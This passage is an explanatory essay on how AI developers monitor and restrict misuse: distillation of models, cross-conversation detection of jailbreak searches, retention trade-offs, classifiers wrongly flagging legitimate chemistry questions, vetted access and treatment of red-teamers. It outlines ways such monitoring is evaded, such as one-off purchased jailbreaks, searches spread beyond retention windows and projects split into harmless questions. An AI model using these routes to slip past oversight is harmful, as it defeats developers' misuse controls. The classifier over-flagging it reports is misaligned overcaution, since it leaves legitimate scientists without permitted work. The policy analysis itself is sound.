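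Distillation, in which someone trains a second model on the first one's answers, is an even clearer case. The copy may have none of the original's safeguards. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* explains that a model trained on many harmless coding answers may also pick up skills useful for cyberattacks. Each request can be innocent, so the developer has to look at the volume and pattern of requests. OpenAI therefore investigates coordinated attempts, and has separately made it harder to extract the model's hidden reasoning. In its internal test with adaptive automated attacks, the average success rate fell from 54.0% on GPT-6 Astra to 0.2% on GPT-6.2 Astra with updated safeguards.

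Monitoring of this kind often comes too late to stop the first harmful answer. It is most useful against long projects and people who need many attempts. It does little against someone who buys a finished jailbreak and uses it once.

Detecting a search for jailbreaks across many conversations also requires developers to keep and compare the conversations of people who have done nothing wrong. Anthropic keeps traffic on Fable 5 for 30 days, so a search spread over three months could still escape notice unless the company kept a longer record of suspicious accounts. Longer storage would catch more of these searches, but would expose more private conversations to staff, hackers and courts. Storing only how many times each account was blocked would be less intrusive and would still reveal repeated failures, but not a project split into harmless questions.

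Mistakes would mainly affect people with legitimate work in the same fields. Anthropic's 2025 classifiers wrongly flagged 26% of a set of very difficult chemistry questions. At that rate, a chemist who asked 20 such questions would have about a 62% chance of being flagged under the rule of five blocks in 20 requests. Anthropic says it can adjust its safety margin, and a wider margin would push more defenders and scientists over such a limit. A developer could reduce the harm by having a person review each case before suspending an account, and by giving borderline blocks less weight than clear ones.

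Vetted access is another way to protect legitimate work. OpenAI gives approved users more capability than the public gets through two programmes, Daybreak for people who defend computer systems and Rosalind for life scientists. Vetting takes time, though, and probably favours people at established institutions over independent researchers.

People who test safeguards have the most difficulty showing that they mean no harm, because they send the same requests as attackers. If a developer bans them, it loses their reports of jailbreaks, and outsiders lose a way to check its claims. Registering accounts for testing would prevent these bans. But to measure how long an attacker can keep going before being banned, the developer would also need a few approved testers on ordinary accounts that the monitoring team doesn't know about.
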